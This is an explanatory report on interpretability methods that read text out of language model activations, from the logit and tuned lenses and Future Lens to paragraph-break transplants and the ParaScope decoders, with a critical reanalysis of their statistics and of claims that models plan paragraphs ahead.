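# Recovering paragraphs of text from language model activations

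## Activations and what it means to read text out of them

A large language model is a program that continues text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of models, try to work out what these numbers encode. Most interpretability tools extract one narrow fact from an activation, such as which word it points towards or whether the sentence behind it is in the past tense. A smaller group of studies aims to produce a whole passage from a single activation. This passage may be the paragraph the model is about to write, the text in its input, or a description of what the model is computing. If this worked well, developers could inspect what a model is going to write before it writes it, but anyone who obtained stored activations could also recover the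 private text behind them.

### One sentence inside a model

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The pieces need not mean anything by themselves. For example, a model may receive "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024).

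The model swaps each token for a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and uses vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that it receives, so that after layer k the vector for a token is

h_k = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k

where h_0 is the vector that the token started with and each u is the update from one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers: whatever one layer adds stays available to the later ones unless one of them removes it. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. A prompt of twelve tokens passing through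 Gemma's 34 layers produces 408 of them.

Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from the stream of one token only into the streams of later tokens. The last token of a text is therefore the only one whose vector can contain information about all the others.

After the final layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat window hides this loop by presenting the reply as one finished block. When a model starts a paragraph, it hasn't yet produced any of the words, so any information about the later sentences that exists at that point is in the activations.

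Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, followed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", through Gemma-3-4B. The right continuation is "Austin". A model that works this out in two steps must first identify the state as Texas, which the prompt never mentions. They used a readout that lists the highest-scoring words for an activation. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" was among the top five words from layer 6 onwards. At the final token, "is", "Texas" entered the top five at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. The model then gave "Austin" a probability of 92%.

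### Three things decoded text can be about

The Dallas prompt illustrates the three kinds of content that researchers try to decode: text the model has read ("Dallas"), text it is about to write ("Austin"), and internal state that is neither ("Texas").

Text that a model has already read can be hard to recover from its activations, because the model does not simply carry a copy of its input up through the layers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict some property from activations, to identify the tokens just before a given position. At the last token of multi-token words and names, the earlier tokens became harder to recover around layer 10 of Llama-2-7b, apparently because the model had merged the fragments into a single unit of meaning. Recovering the full input is a separate research problem, called inversion, and it is the one that matters for privacy.

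An ambitious goal is to recover the whole next paragraph before the model writes it. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, using the activations at a single paragraph break.

Internal state is the least familiar of the three. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model output the count, while its activations at intermediate layers favoured words such as "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. Single words like these give little detail about the internal state. Natural language autoencoders, a more recent tool, describe it in whole sentences.

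Some kinds of decoded text are easier to check than others. Researchers can compare a reconstruction of the input with the real input, and a forecast of the next paragraph with the paragraph the model then writes. For a description of the model's internal state, there is no original text to compare it with, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what happens when they change the activation.

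### Readouts that stop at a few tokens

The oldest of these tools, the logit lens, dates from 2020. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the vector from the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. If W is the unembedding matrix and h_k is the vector from layer k, the lens computes softmax(W · norm(h_k)), where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 activation at "Tower". The lens often gives unrelated words at early layers, but its output gets closer to the model's actual answer at later ones.

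The logit lens assumes that all layers store information in the same coordinates as the last one, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The early reading of "Texas" came from the Anthropic researchers' Jacobian lens. This lens measures how a small change to an activation shifts the model's present and later outputs, averages that effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to translate from each layer to the last. It can read some content at much earlier layers than the logit lens can, but in its basic form it can still identify only concepts that fit into a single token.

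Reading further ahead required a different technique called patching, which overwrites an activation in one run of a model with an activation saved from another run. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and sees that it answers "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the saved activation pasted in. If the answer changes to "Paris", that one vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts in this setting. If the answer doesn't change, the difference is somewhere else.

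Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, used patching to test how many tokens ahead a single activation contains information about. They tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on the next token and the three after it. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They saved the activation at "in" and pasted it over the activation at the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the saved activation holds information about more than the next token, the model should now continue the unrelated prompt with "New York City" as well. In the paper's formulation, the second run also receives, as text, the tokens the original run generated before the target, so the model already has "New" in its input when it predicts "York".

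Ordinary prompts revealed little, so Pal and colleagues also optimised a prompt of ten artificial vectors, which correspond to no real words, to reveal what the pasted activation contained. With this prompt, accuracy on tokens beyond the next one peaked at just over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which is based only on how often one token follows another. Accuracy on these later tokens was highest at the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer, so the longer-range information seems to be in a different part of the model. When the method's confidence was above 90%, its prediction for the token after next was right 95% of the time. Pal and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-J, and used only cases where it had predicted the next token correctly, which probably inflates these figures. Still, the gap over the bigram baseline is wide enough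 to conclude that a single activation contains some information about tokens beyond the next.

### Why a paragraph is harder

Four tokens make a phrase. A paragraph may run to a hundred, and the difficulty grows in more ways than one.

GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,400 entries, so a lens can score every candidate for the next token. But there are 50,400 to the hundredth power possible hundred-token passages, roughly 1 followed by 470 zeros, which is too many for any method to score. The decoder therefore has to compose its text, in practice using a language model, and the result also depends on what that model has learned about how paragraphs usually go.

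There is also no single correct wording for a decoder to recover, because a model that chooses its tokens partly at random will write the same paragraph differently each time. In *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote paragraphs a second time with the full preceding text in view. Even then, the second versions averaged 0.82 for similarity to the first, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Counting matching words is therefore a poor test of a decoder, which could get the content right in different words.

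Researchers usually compare meanings instead. A sentence embedding model converts a whole text into one vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the vectors' lengths so that only their directions affect the value. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Some papers report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity.

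Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, standing roughly for engineering, cooking and factual tone, and consider three invented texts:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains. | (4, 0, 3) | 1.00 |
| The bridge opened in 1974 and carries only cars. | (3, 0, 4) | 0.96 |
| The soup needs an hour on a low heat. | (0, 4, 3) | 0.36 |

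Each vector has length 5, so the second row comes to (4×3 + 0×0 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but the example shows the weakness of the measure. The two bridge sentences disagree on both facts they state and still score close to the maximum, because they share a topic and a style. A high similarity shows that a decoder found the subject, but is much weaker evidence that it got the facts right.

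In real experiments too, the decoder with the higher similarity score can recover less detail. Pochinkov and colleagues compared two decoders of the next paragraph, whose outputs averaged 0.55 and 0.43 in similarity to the true paragraph. When a language model graded the same outputs for detail, the first decoder shared at least moderately specific details with the true paragraph in 3% of cases, and the second in 15%. They also warn that embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text, which would favour a decoder that gets only the opening words right.

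### Decodable and used

If a decoder produces the right text, the information is decodable, meaning that some method can extract it from the activation. Showing that the model was using this information, perhaps to plan the paragraph, also requires evidence that changing the information changes what the model does.

In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" and again, at a later layer, at the final token "is". Zahedi and colleagues edited the activations at each place, removing the component that reads as "Texas" and adding one that reads as "California". At "Dallas", the edit changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 such pairs of US states, it produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at the best layer, while random edits never did. At the final token, the same edit produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas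 prompt it made the model answer "California". So the model works out the capital from the information at "Dallas", and the "Texas" at the final token contributes almost nothing to that step. A readout alone would not reveal this difference, because it would show "Texas" in both places. The evidence comes from one model and from questions with one-word answers, but one clear case is enough to show that information can be readable without the model using it.

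*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) studied this problem before these tools existed. It trained models on tasks in which a chosen property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not affect the right answer. If a probe can still recover the tense from such a model, it has found information that the model did not need for the task.

Even the weaker claim, that the information is in the activation at all, can be wrong, because a powerful decoder may infer things that the model never represented. Imagine an activation that encodes only "recipe, chocolate cake". A decoder with a good command of English could turn that into a paragraph about preheating the oven and greasing the tin, and the paragraph might well match what the model writes next, because most cake recipes go that way. The match would be weak evidence that the activation encoded those details. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a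 review of the method, raises the same concern about probes, that a more complex probe is more likely to pick up features the network does not use. The usual safeguard is to compare the decoder with a guesser that has the same general knowledge but no access to the activation. The bigram baseline in *Future Lens* is a simple version of this, but a rigorous test of decoded paragraphs needs a much better guesser.

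A failed decoder, on the other hand, does not prove absence. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, has it, low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or only that the probe is too weak to find it. Pal and colleagues have a striking instance. For activations at tokens of four or more characters, taken from layer 14, hand-written prompts recovered the token after next 18% of the time and the optimised prompt 52% of the time. The activations were the same. Someone who had stopped at the hand-written prompts would have concluded that there was little to find. (The optimised prompt is open to the opposite suspicion, since it had 10,000 training examples from which to learn what tends to follow what.)

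The two lenses similarly give different results for Dallas. Across the US questions, the logit lens typically shows the state at the city token only from layer 22. Edits at layer 21 redirected the answer, so the model was relying on information that this lens did not yet show. The Jacobian lens shows the state from about layer 7, but it also misses information. When Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma words and asked for their opposites, the Jacobian lens at layer 4 ranked the word only about 200th at its own token. Yet replacing the whole activation with one from a different word changed the answer to the new word's opposite in 80% of cases.

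## Transplanting one paragraph break into an empty prompt

Pal and colleagues showed that a pasted activation can carry a phrase of a few tokens into an unrelated prompt. In September 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues tried the same kind of patching on a whole paragraph in a short NeurIPS workshop paper. They pasted the activations of a paragraph break token (the double newline between two paragraphs) into a prompt that contained nothing else, then had the model generate text. Anything specific that the new text shares with the original paragraph must have come through that token, and the rest comes from the model's general tendencies.

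### From two topics to one token

Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers. Each prompt asked it to write a set number of words about one topic and then the same number about another, without headings or comments. The model wrote 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs, or 1,000 in total. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was a low 0.3, so the 50 texts for each pair were probably very similar.

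They first checked whether the change of topic shows up in the model's attention. On average, tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. Over the first 18 layers, attention outputs also became more alike within a paragraph and less alike across the two paragraphs. This contrast faded from layer 30 onwards. If tokens in the second paragraph hardly attend to the first, the break between the paragraphs is a sensible place to look for information about what comes next.

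However, these averages can hide the behaviour of individual heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Pochinkov and colleagues added up the weights of all the heads, so a few that attend to a distant token would barely affect the total. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found such specialised heads in Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from the next generation. In rhyming couplets, five heads carried nearly all of the rhyme information that reached the line break.

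The transplant itself has four steps:

1. The model writes both paragraphs in the ordinary way, and the experimenters save the activations of the paragraph break token at every layer.
2. They start a fresh run whose whole prompt is a start-of-text marker and a paragraph break.
3. At that break, they overwrite the activation at each layer with the saved one.
4. The model writes on from there.

The transplant moves all of a single token's activations, one per layer. The last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the first word of the new text. These probabilities should be the same as in the original run. The activations at lower layers can influence every later word, because attention at each new token can copy information from the patched position. The new run does not include the original prompt, which names both topics.

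To compare the results, Pochinkov and colleagues converted each text into a vector with a sentence embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and measured cosine distances. They also mapped the texts with t-SNE, which reduces the vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep similar texts close together. For each prompt, the transplanted texts landed on or near the cluster of originals, while texts from an untouched empty prompt were scattered at random. So the topic generally survived the transplant. The map shows little beyond that, because texts on the same topic tend to cluster together even when their specific content differs.

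### Giving the baseline the first words

An untouched empty prompt is a weak baseline for the transplant, because patching the final layer effectively gives the model its next token. Suppose the original paragraph begins with "Renewable energy". The transplanted run then starts with "Renewable", and a model that has just written "Renewable" will probably go on to write about energy whether or not the other 41 layers carried anything useful.

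Pochinkov and colleagues therefore helped the baseline too by adding the first one or two tokens of the real paragraph to the empty prompt before letting the model continue. They later called this a cheat-k baseline, where k is the number of revealed tokens.

| What the empty prompt received | Mean cosine distance to the original | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| The first token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
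| The first two tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| The transplanted activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

With no help, the model writes text essentially unrelated to the original. The transplant does far better than revealing one token, which is the help the final layer provides, so the activations at the other layers must have contributed something too. Its advantage over revealing two tokens is much smaller. Revealing two tokens achieves 88% of the whole improvement from 0.973 to 0.214 (calculated here from the published means). Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that most, but not all, of the information seems to be in the first two generated tokens.

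Two tokens can be enough to identify a topic, and the model can then use its general knowledge to write a typical paragraph about it. A break token that encoded only the topic would produce much the same score, so this result doesn't show that the paragraph break encodes two words.

The measure may also overstate the baseline's performance. Pochinkov and colleagues warned in 2025 that embedding models overweight the opening of a text, and a baseline with two revealed tokens has the correct opening. How much this matters depends on whether the embedded text included the revealed tokens, which the 2024 paper does not state.

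### How large the advantage is

The transplant beats two revealed tokens by 0.089, and the paper reports a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. With enough samples, even a small gap produces a tiny p-value, so the p-value is a poor guide to how much better the transplant is.

A more useful number compares the gap with the ordinary spread of the results. The paper doesn't give one, but its means and standard deviations are enough to calculate it:

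d = (0.303 − 0.214) / √((0.239² + 0.210²) / 2) = 0.089 / 0.225 ≈ 0.40

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so this is a moderate advantage. If the distances followed bell curves, which they probably do only roughly, a randomly chosen transplanted text would be closer to its original than a randomly chosen two-token text about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

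A second problem is that the p-value seems to have been calculated as if the 1,000 texts in each group were independent samples, since that assumption gives almost exactly the reported t-statistic of −8.79. Each group actually contains 50 texts from each of 20 prompts. If the transplant works well for one topic, it will tend to work well for all 50 texts on it, so the later ones add little new evidence.

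The standard correction divides the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. The paper doesn't report ρ, so it has to be assumed. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 texts are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, and the magnitude of t falls to 3.6, which is still strong evidence. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 39, and the magnitude of t falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold of about 2. Both groups cover the same 20 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could recover some of the lost precision, but that would require the average for each prompt, which the paper doesn't give.

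Ma and Rui handle this problem more carefully in their patching experiments. They draw 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts and treat each pair, rather than each sample, as the independent unit. As a result, one of their main estimates, 63%, has a wide interval, from 48% to 78%.

The advantage over two revealed tokens is therefore plausible, but less certain than the p-value makes it look. The advantage over one revealed token is much more certain, because the gap is 0.402 and t would still be about 5 even if each prompt counted as a single sample.

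### Topics that take more than two words

If a topic has a short name, two revealed tokens may nearly spell it out. Longer or more specific topics should therefore better test whether the break token holds information beyond the next couple of words. Pochinkov and colleagues tried dozens of these and had the impression that the token captures only part of the topic, but this evidence is anecdotal because they did not run the full experiment.

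One such topic was "Alternative energy storage". The original paragraph began by calling it a crucial topic. All three transplanted texts printed in the paper began with alternative energy sources and went on to solar panels and wind, without mentioning storage.

The result was worse for "Astrophysics recent findings". Two of the transplanted texts began with recent advancements in artificial intelligence and the third with recent research on AI in healthcare, so they kept the idea of something recent but not the topic of astrophysics. A third topic, "Renewable energy sources", produced what the paper calls a very unusual case, in which all three texts opened with a disclaimer about general information or ethics. Two then discussed renewable energy, and the other was again about AI in healthcare.

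AI in healthcare is unrelated to either topic. It seems to be something the model writes about when it has little other information, although the paper doesn't test this. Such text would be a problem for anyone using the method as a monitor, because it is as fluent as the text about energy, and a reader who had only the transplanted text could not tell which parts came from the activations.

These examples are some evidence against the idea that the final layer reveals the next token. The astrophysics original began with "Astrophysics" and the renewable energy original with "Renewable", but none of their six transplanted texts began with the same word as its original. Random sampling might explain this if the originals could easily have begun differently, but a temperature of 0.3 should produce at least some matches. If transplants often miss the first word, the baseline with revealed tokens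 gets more help than the transplant, which makes the comparison less favorable to the transplant than Pochinkov and colleagues intended.

It is also hard to tell whether the break token lacked the missing content or the empty run failed to use it. In a follow-up post about a later version of the method, Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that failures mostly come from the model losing the transferred information, and suggest that scaling up the pasted activations might help. But there is a good reason why the break token might hold only a rough version of the topic. In the original run, the model can attend to the full prompt throughout, so it can get the word "storage" from there when it needs it.

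### A plan or a copied instruction

Pochinkov and colleagues present the experiment as a measure of how far the model has planned the paragraph by the time it starts writing. But the prompt had already named the second topic, and attention can copy that topic into the paragraph break, which comes after the prompt. A model that copied "alternative energy" and had planned nothing else about the paragraph would produce much the same results.

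The follow-up post says the 2024 prompts told the model not to mention either topic explicitly, so that the first token wouldn't give the topic away. The paper mentions no such rule, and its sample texts name their topics freely. If the prompts did include this rule, the revealed tokens would be less informative and the comparison stricter, but the main objection would still apply because the prompt would still contain both topics.

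A cleaner test would use content that the model has to choose. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran a test close to this. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal, without saying which. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then patched that token's activations, at all layers, into the last token of a different story prompt. In all six models they patched, the output switched to the first story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

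Ma and Rui patched the line break in the middle of a rhyming couplet, again at all layers at once. The first line determines the rhyme, but the prompt doesn't contain the word that will complete it. In 13 of their 14 models, the patch moved the second line to the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. In the other, Gemma-3-27B, it did so 67% of the time. For the three models closest in size to the one in the 2024 experiment, the rate was 2% (Qwen3-8B) and zero (Llama-3 8B and Gemma-3-12B).

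These results make the planning interpretation less likely but don't settle the question. In both experiments the receiving prompt still contained its own story or first line, which competed with the pasted activations. An empty prompt has no such text, so even weak information could have a visible effect there. The missing experiment is the original transplant with the model free to choose the second topic, for example when asked to write about house cleaning and then about anything else. It would take little compute, since generating all the texts for the 2024 comparison took 24 hours on two graphics cards.

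Even a positive result there would leave open what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen list Pochinkov's paragraph decoding among the studies that treat successful decoding as proof of a plan. They object that a probe could easily predict the future tokens of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model plans nothing. For them, planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word or idea and also shapes the text in between so that the word or idea fits.

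The transplant partly meets the first condition, because the pasted activations cause the model to write about the topic, but it doesn't test the second. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between planning and improvisation, in which the model chooses each token as it goes. A model could hold only "renewable energy" at the paragraph break and improvise every sentence after it, and the text generated from the transplant would still be close to the original.

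The topic could also be present without any preparation for later sentences, because a model needs it to write the first word of a paragraph about renewable energy. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now because later tokens will need it, from breadcrumbs, where information that helps predict the next token happens to be useful later too. Its experiments on GPT-2, a small early model, favoured breadcrumbs, but it also found that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

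Evidence from the same family of models as the transplant experiment supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features of Gemma 2 help a simple classifier predict up to five tokens ahead. The pre-cached features contributed less than the features that directly help predict the next token. Five tokens is much shorter than a paragraph, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

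The follow-up post makes only cautious claims about planning. It distinguishes explicit steering, where a model represents where the text should end up and would return to that goal if disturbed, from implicit steering, where the model follows learned patterns from one step to the next. The post presents implicit steering as the better description, based on its own experiments, mostly with a smaller Llama model.

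The 2024 paper also acknowledges that abrupt switches between unrelated topics are unlike most writing. When a text stays on one subject, it is harder to tell whether information in the model's activations is left over from earlier paragraphs or prepared for the next one. Pochinkov and colleagues nevertheless reused the transplant on more ordinary texts in 2025, under the name Continuation ParaScope.

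## Decoding the next paragraph with and without a trained map

In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues tried the transplant on only 20 pairs of unrelated topics. In October 2025, they ran it on a much larger and more ordinary collection of texts, alongside a second decoder they trained for the task.

They also propose what they call the planning decodability hypothesis, under which a model plans at some scale, such as the paragraph, if a method can decode information about content at that scale before the model writes it. This definition makes planning measurable without any claim about how the model does it, but it is broad enough that even a topic copied from the prompt counts as a plan.

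The texts come from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta with 28 layers. Pochinkov and colleagues took passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used another model to turn each one into a writing prompt that gives a type of document, a title, a few topics and a rough length. Llama then wrote a million texts, one per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3. Pochinkov and colleagues split these at every double newline into about 10 million paragraphs, some of which are only headings. Using Llama's own writing matters because a human author's next paragraph might be one that Llama would never have written, and there would be no reason to expect Llama's activations to contain information about it.

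### Two ways to read the same token

Both decoders start from the activations at a paragraph break. The Continuation ParaScope is the transplant described above. It generates up to 128 tokens and needs no training.

The TAE ParaScope uses a text autoencoder, a model that compresses a text into one vector and expands that vector back into text. If a simple calculation can turn Llama's activations into the vector that the autoencoder would give the next paragraph, the autoencoder can write that paragraph out. The procedure has four steps:

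1. Each layer of Llama adds two updates to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The decoder collects both updates from each of the last 12 layers, which gives 24 vectors.
2. It normalises every number in these vectors by subtracting that number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a wide range don't dominate. The means and standard deviations come from about 100,000 paragraph breaks.
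3. A linear map converts the normalised numbers z into a predicted vector ŝ = Wz + b, which has 1,024 numbers. Training adjusts W and b to bring ŝ close to the autoencoder's vector for the real next paragraph.
4. The autoencoder's decoder turns ŝ into text.

The map is linear but large. Llama 3.2 3B uses vectors of 3,072 numbers, so the input has 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 numbers, and W has 73,728 × 1,024, or about 75.5 million, weights. Pochinkov and colleagues trained it on 100,000 paragraphs. That is 755 weights per paragraph, but each paragraph supplies 1,024 target numbers. The map therefore amounts to 1,024 separate regressions, each with 73,728 weights and 100,000 examples, or about 1.4 examples per weight.

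This is still very few. An exact least-squares fit would absorb much of the noise in the training paragraphs and do badly on new ones. But ten passes through the data in batches of 1,024 come to fewer than 1,000 small updates, so training stopped well short of an exact fit. Overfitting would also lower the score on new paragraphs. More weights don't seem to help. A nonlinear map with a hidden layer of 8,192 units scored 0.50 on one similarity measure, compared with 0.51 for the linear map.

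### What SONAR keeps

The autoencoder is SONAR, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built at Meta for translation between 200 languages. Its encoder computes a vector for each token and averages these into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder writes the text from this vector alone.

A single vector can hold enough information to reproduce a sentence almost word for word. Duquenne and colleagues trained one test version with equal weight on copying the input and translating it. When reproducing its input, it scored 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, but sentences with the same meaning in different languages were further apart. For the final version, they combined translation with a penalty for placing translations of the same sentence far apart, and gave very little weight to restoring corrupted text. This version tends to paraphrase, so its BLEU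 score for reproducing the input is 41.7. In their example, it changes "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages".

Paraphrasing is mostly harmless for this purpose, but SONAR can also change facts. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a forum post, gives an example in which SONAR turned a sentence about embedding text in French and decoding it in English into one that says the text is decoded into French. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Large Concept Models*, that SONAR reproduces sentences less accurately when they are longer than about 250 characters, and many paragraphs are longer than that.

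Duquenne and colleagues also warn that the decoder may restore information from its own language modelling rather than from the vector. A fluent, plausible detail in the TAE ParaScope's output therefore may not come from Llama's activations.

### How close the decoded paragraphs come

Pochinkov and colleagues compared both decoders with several baselines. The weakest is text that Llama writes from an empty prompt. The cheat-5 baseline adds the first five tokens of the true paragraph to that prompt. The researchers left out cases where those tokens would make up more than half of the paragraph. For regeneration, Llama receives the full preceding text and writes the paragraph again. The SONAR round trip encodes and decodes the true paragraph, so it measures how much the autoencoder loses. The similarity scores come from the embedding model Qwen3. The last column, calculated for this report,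 shows how far each score lies along the range from the empty-prompt score to the regeneration score.

| Text compared with the true paragraph | Mean cosine similarity | Position between empty prompt and regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt (random baseline) | 0.20 | 0% |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 37% |
| Cheat-5 | 0.50 | 48% |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 56% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 100% |
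| SONAR round trip | 0.94 | above the range |

Both decoders clearly beat the empty prompt, so they recover some information about the paragraph. The round trip scores high, so SONAR's compression accounts for little of the TAE version's shortfall. Most of the loss happens earlier, when the linear map predicts the vector.

Similarity scores can be high even when facts are missing, so Pochinkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade the texts against a rubric. The rubric's subject scale runs from −1 to 4, where 2 means a related field (such as history for archaeology), 3 means the same subject and 4 means exactly the same focus. Its detail scale runs from −1 to 3, where 1 means basic shared details without specifics and 2 means shared details with some supporting facts.

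| Share of outputs | TAE | Continuation | Revealed tokens | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related subject or better | 76% | 43% | 51% (ten tokens) | 99% |
| At least moderate detail | 3% | 15% | 17% (five tokens) | 79% |

The TAE version identifies the subject much more often, although its 76% includes outputs that are only in a neighbouring field. The Continuation version recovers moderate detail five times as often, but the two are nearly level at the lower threshold of minimal detail, with 57% for TAE and 52% for Continuation. Both recover far less detail than regeneration, which itself fails in a fifth of cases because Llama doesn't write the same facts every time. The Continuation texts were also graded as more coherent.

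### Why one decoder keeps the topic

Two of the five randomly chosen examples in the paper show the difference:

| | Original | TAE | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | Opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers" and advises readers to act on them | Opens with "Understanding your migraine disorders", then repeats itself about managing and preventing symptoms | Opens with "Understanding the importance of sleep" and is about sleep throughout |
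| Poetry conference | The 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, with over 200 participants | The "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, on its 35th anniversary | A template for a conference report, with blanks for the year, date, place and field |

Both TAE versions have the right subject. The conference's name is only one letter off, which suggests that part of the name survived, but the decoder made up the city, the year and the anniversary. Both Continuation versions are the right kind of paragraph but lack the subject. None of the five examples shows Continuation recovering specific facts. This isn't surprising, because at a success rate of 15%, five random examples would include no success 44% of the time.

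The training of the linear map probably explains much of this pattern. Llama could continue a document in many ways, and the map has to give one vector for all of them. If training penalises the squared distance between the prediction and the true vector s, the best prediction from activations h is the average of the possibilities:

ŝ = E[s | h]

Barrault and colleagues note the same difficulty in their work on predicting SONAR vectors, where one context may have many plausible continuations with different meanings. An average of these continuations keeps what they share, usually the topic, and blurs the details on which they differ.

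To see how this affects the scores, suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the city, and Llama were equally likely to write about a poetry conference in Toronto, with vector (4, 3), or one in Cologne, with vector (4, −3).

| Prediction | Similarity if the text says Toronto | Similarity if the text says Cologne | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, (4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
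| Toronto, (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The first prediction never names the city, but it has the higher average similarity because the second names the right city only half the time and scores much lower when it is wrong. The TAE version behaves like the first prediction. The Continuation version behaves like the second, because Llama writes one token at a time and so produces one particular paragraph. The details can be right if the pasted activations steer Llama well, but otherwise the text drifts to another topic, such as sleep or, in another of the five examples, quantum computing.

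SONAR's decoder then has to name a city even when the predicted vector doesn't specify one. It may also work poorly on such vectors, because the average of several paragraphs' vectors may not resemble the vector of any real paragraph. The comments under *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describe an informal test that added random noise to SONAR vectors. Decoding began to break down once the cosine similarity to the original vector fell below about 0.9. The linear map's predictions are probably less similar than that to the correct vectors, which would explain the repetitive sentences about migraine.

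The TAE version also benefits from training, so averaging is only part of the explanation. Its map could learn how Llama encodes topics from 100,000 examples, while the Continuation version depends on Llama using pasted activations in a setting it never encountered in training.

The two decoders also do well on partly different paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank the paragraphs in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.43 between the TAE and Continuation versions, compared with 0.82 between the linear and nonlinear TAE maps. A reader would therefore probably learn more from both outputs than from either alone, but would still need a way to tell which one to believe.

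### From a paragraph to an outline

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode a whole document before Llama had written any of it. They had a larger Llama model outline each text in four or five points and encoded the outline as a single SONAR vector. They then trained the same kind of linear map to predict that vector from the activations at the newline after the prompt.

The decoded outlines had at least a minor subject match with the real ones in 61% of cases and at least minimal shared detail in 24%. The subject score is less impressive than it sounds. The prompt had just given Llama the title and the main topics, so a decoder that recovered only the prompt should have scored well on subject.

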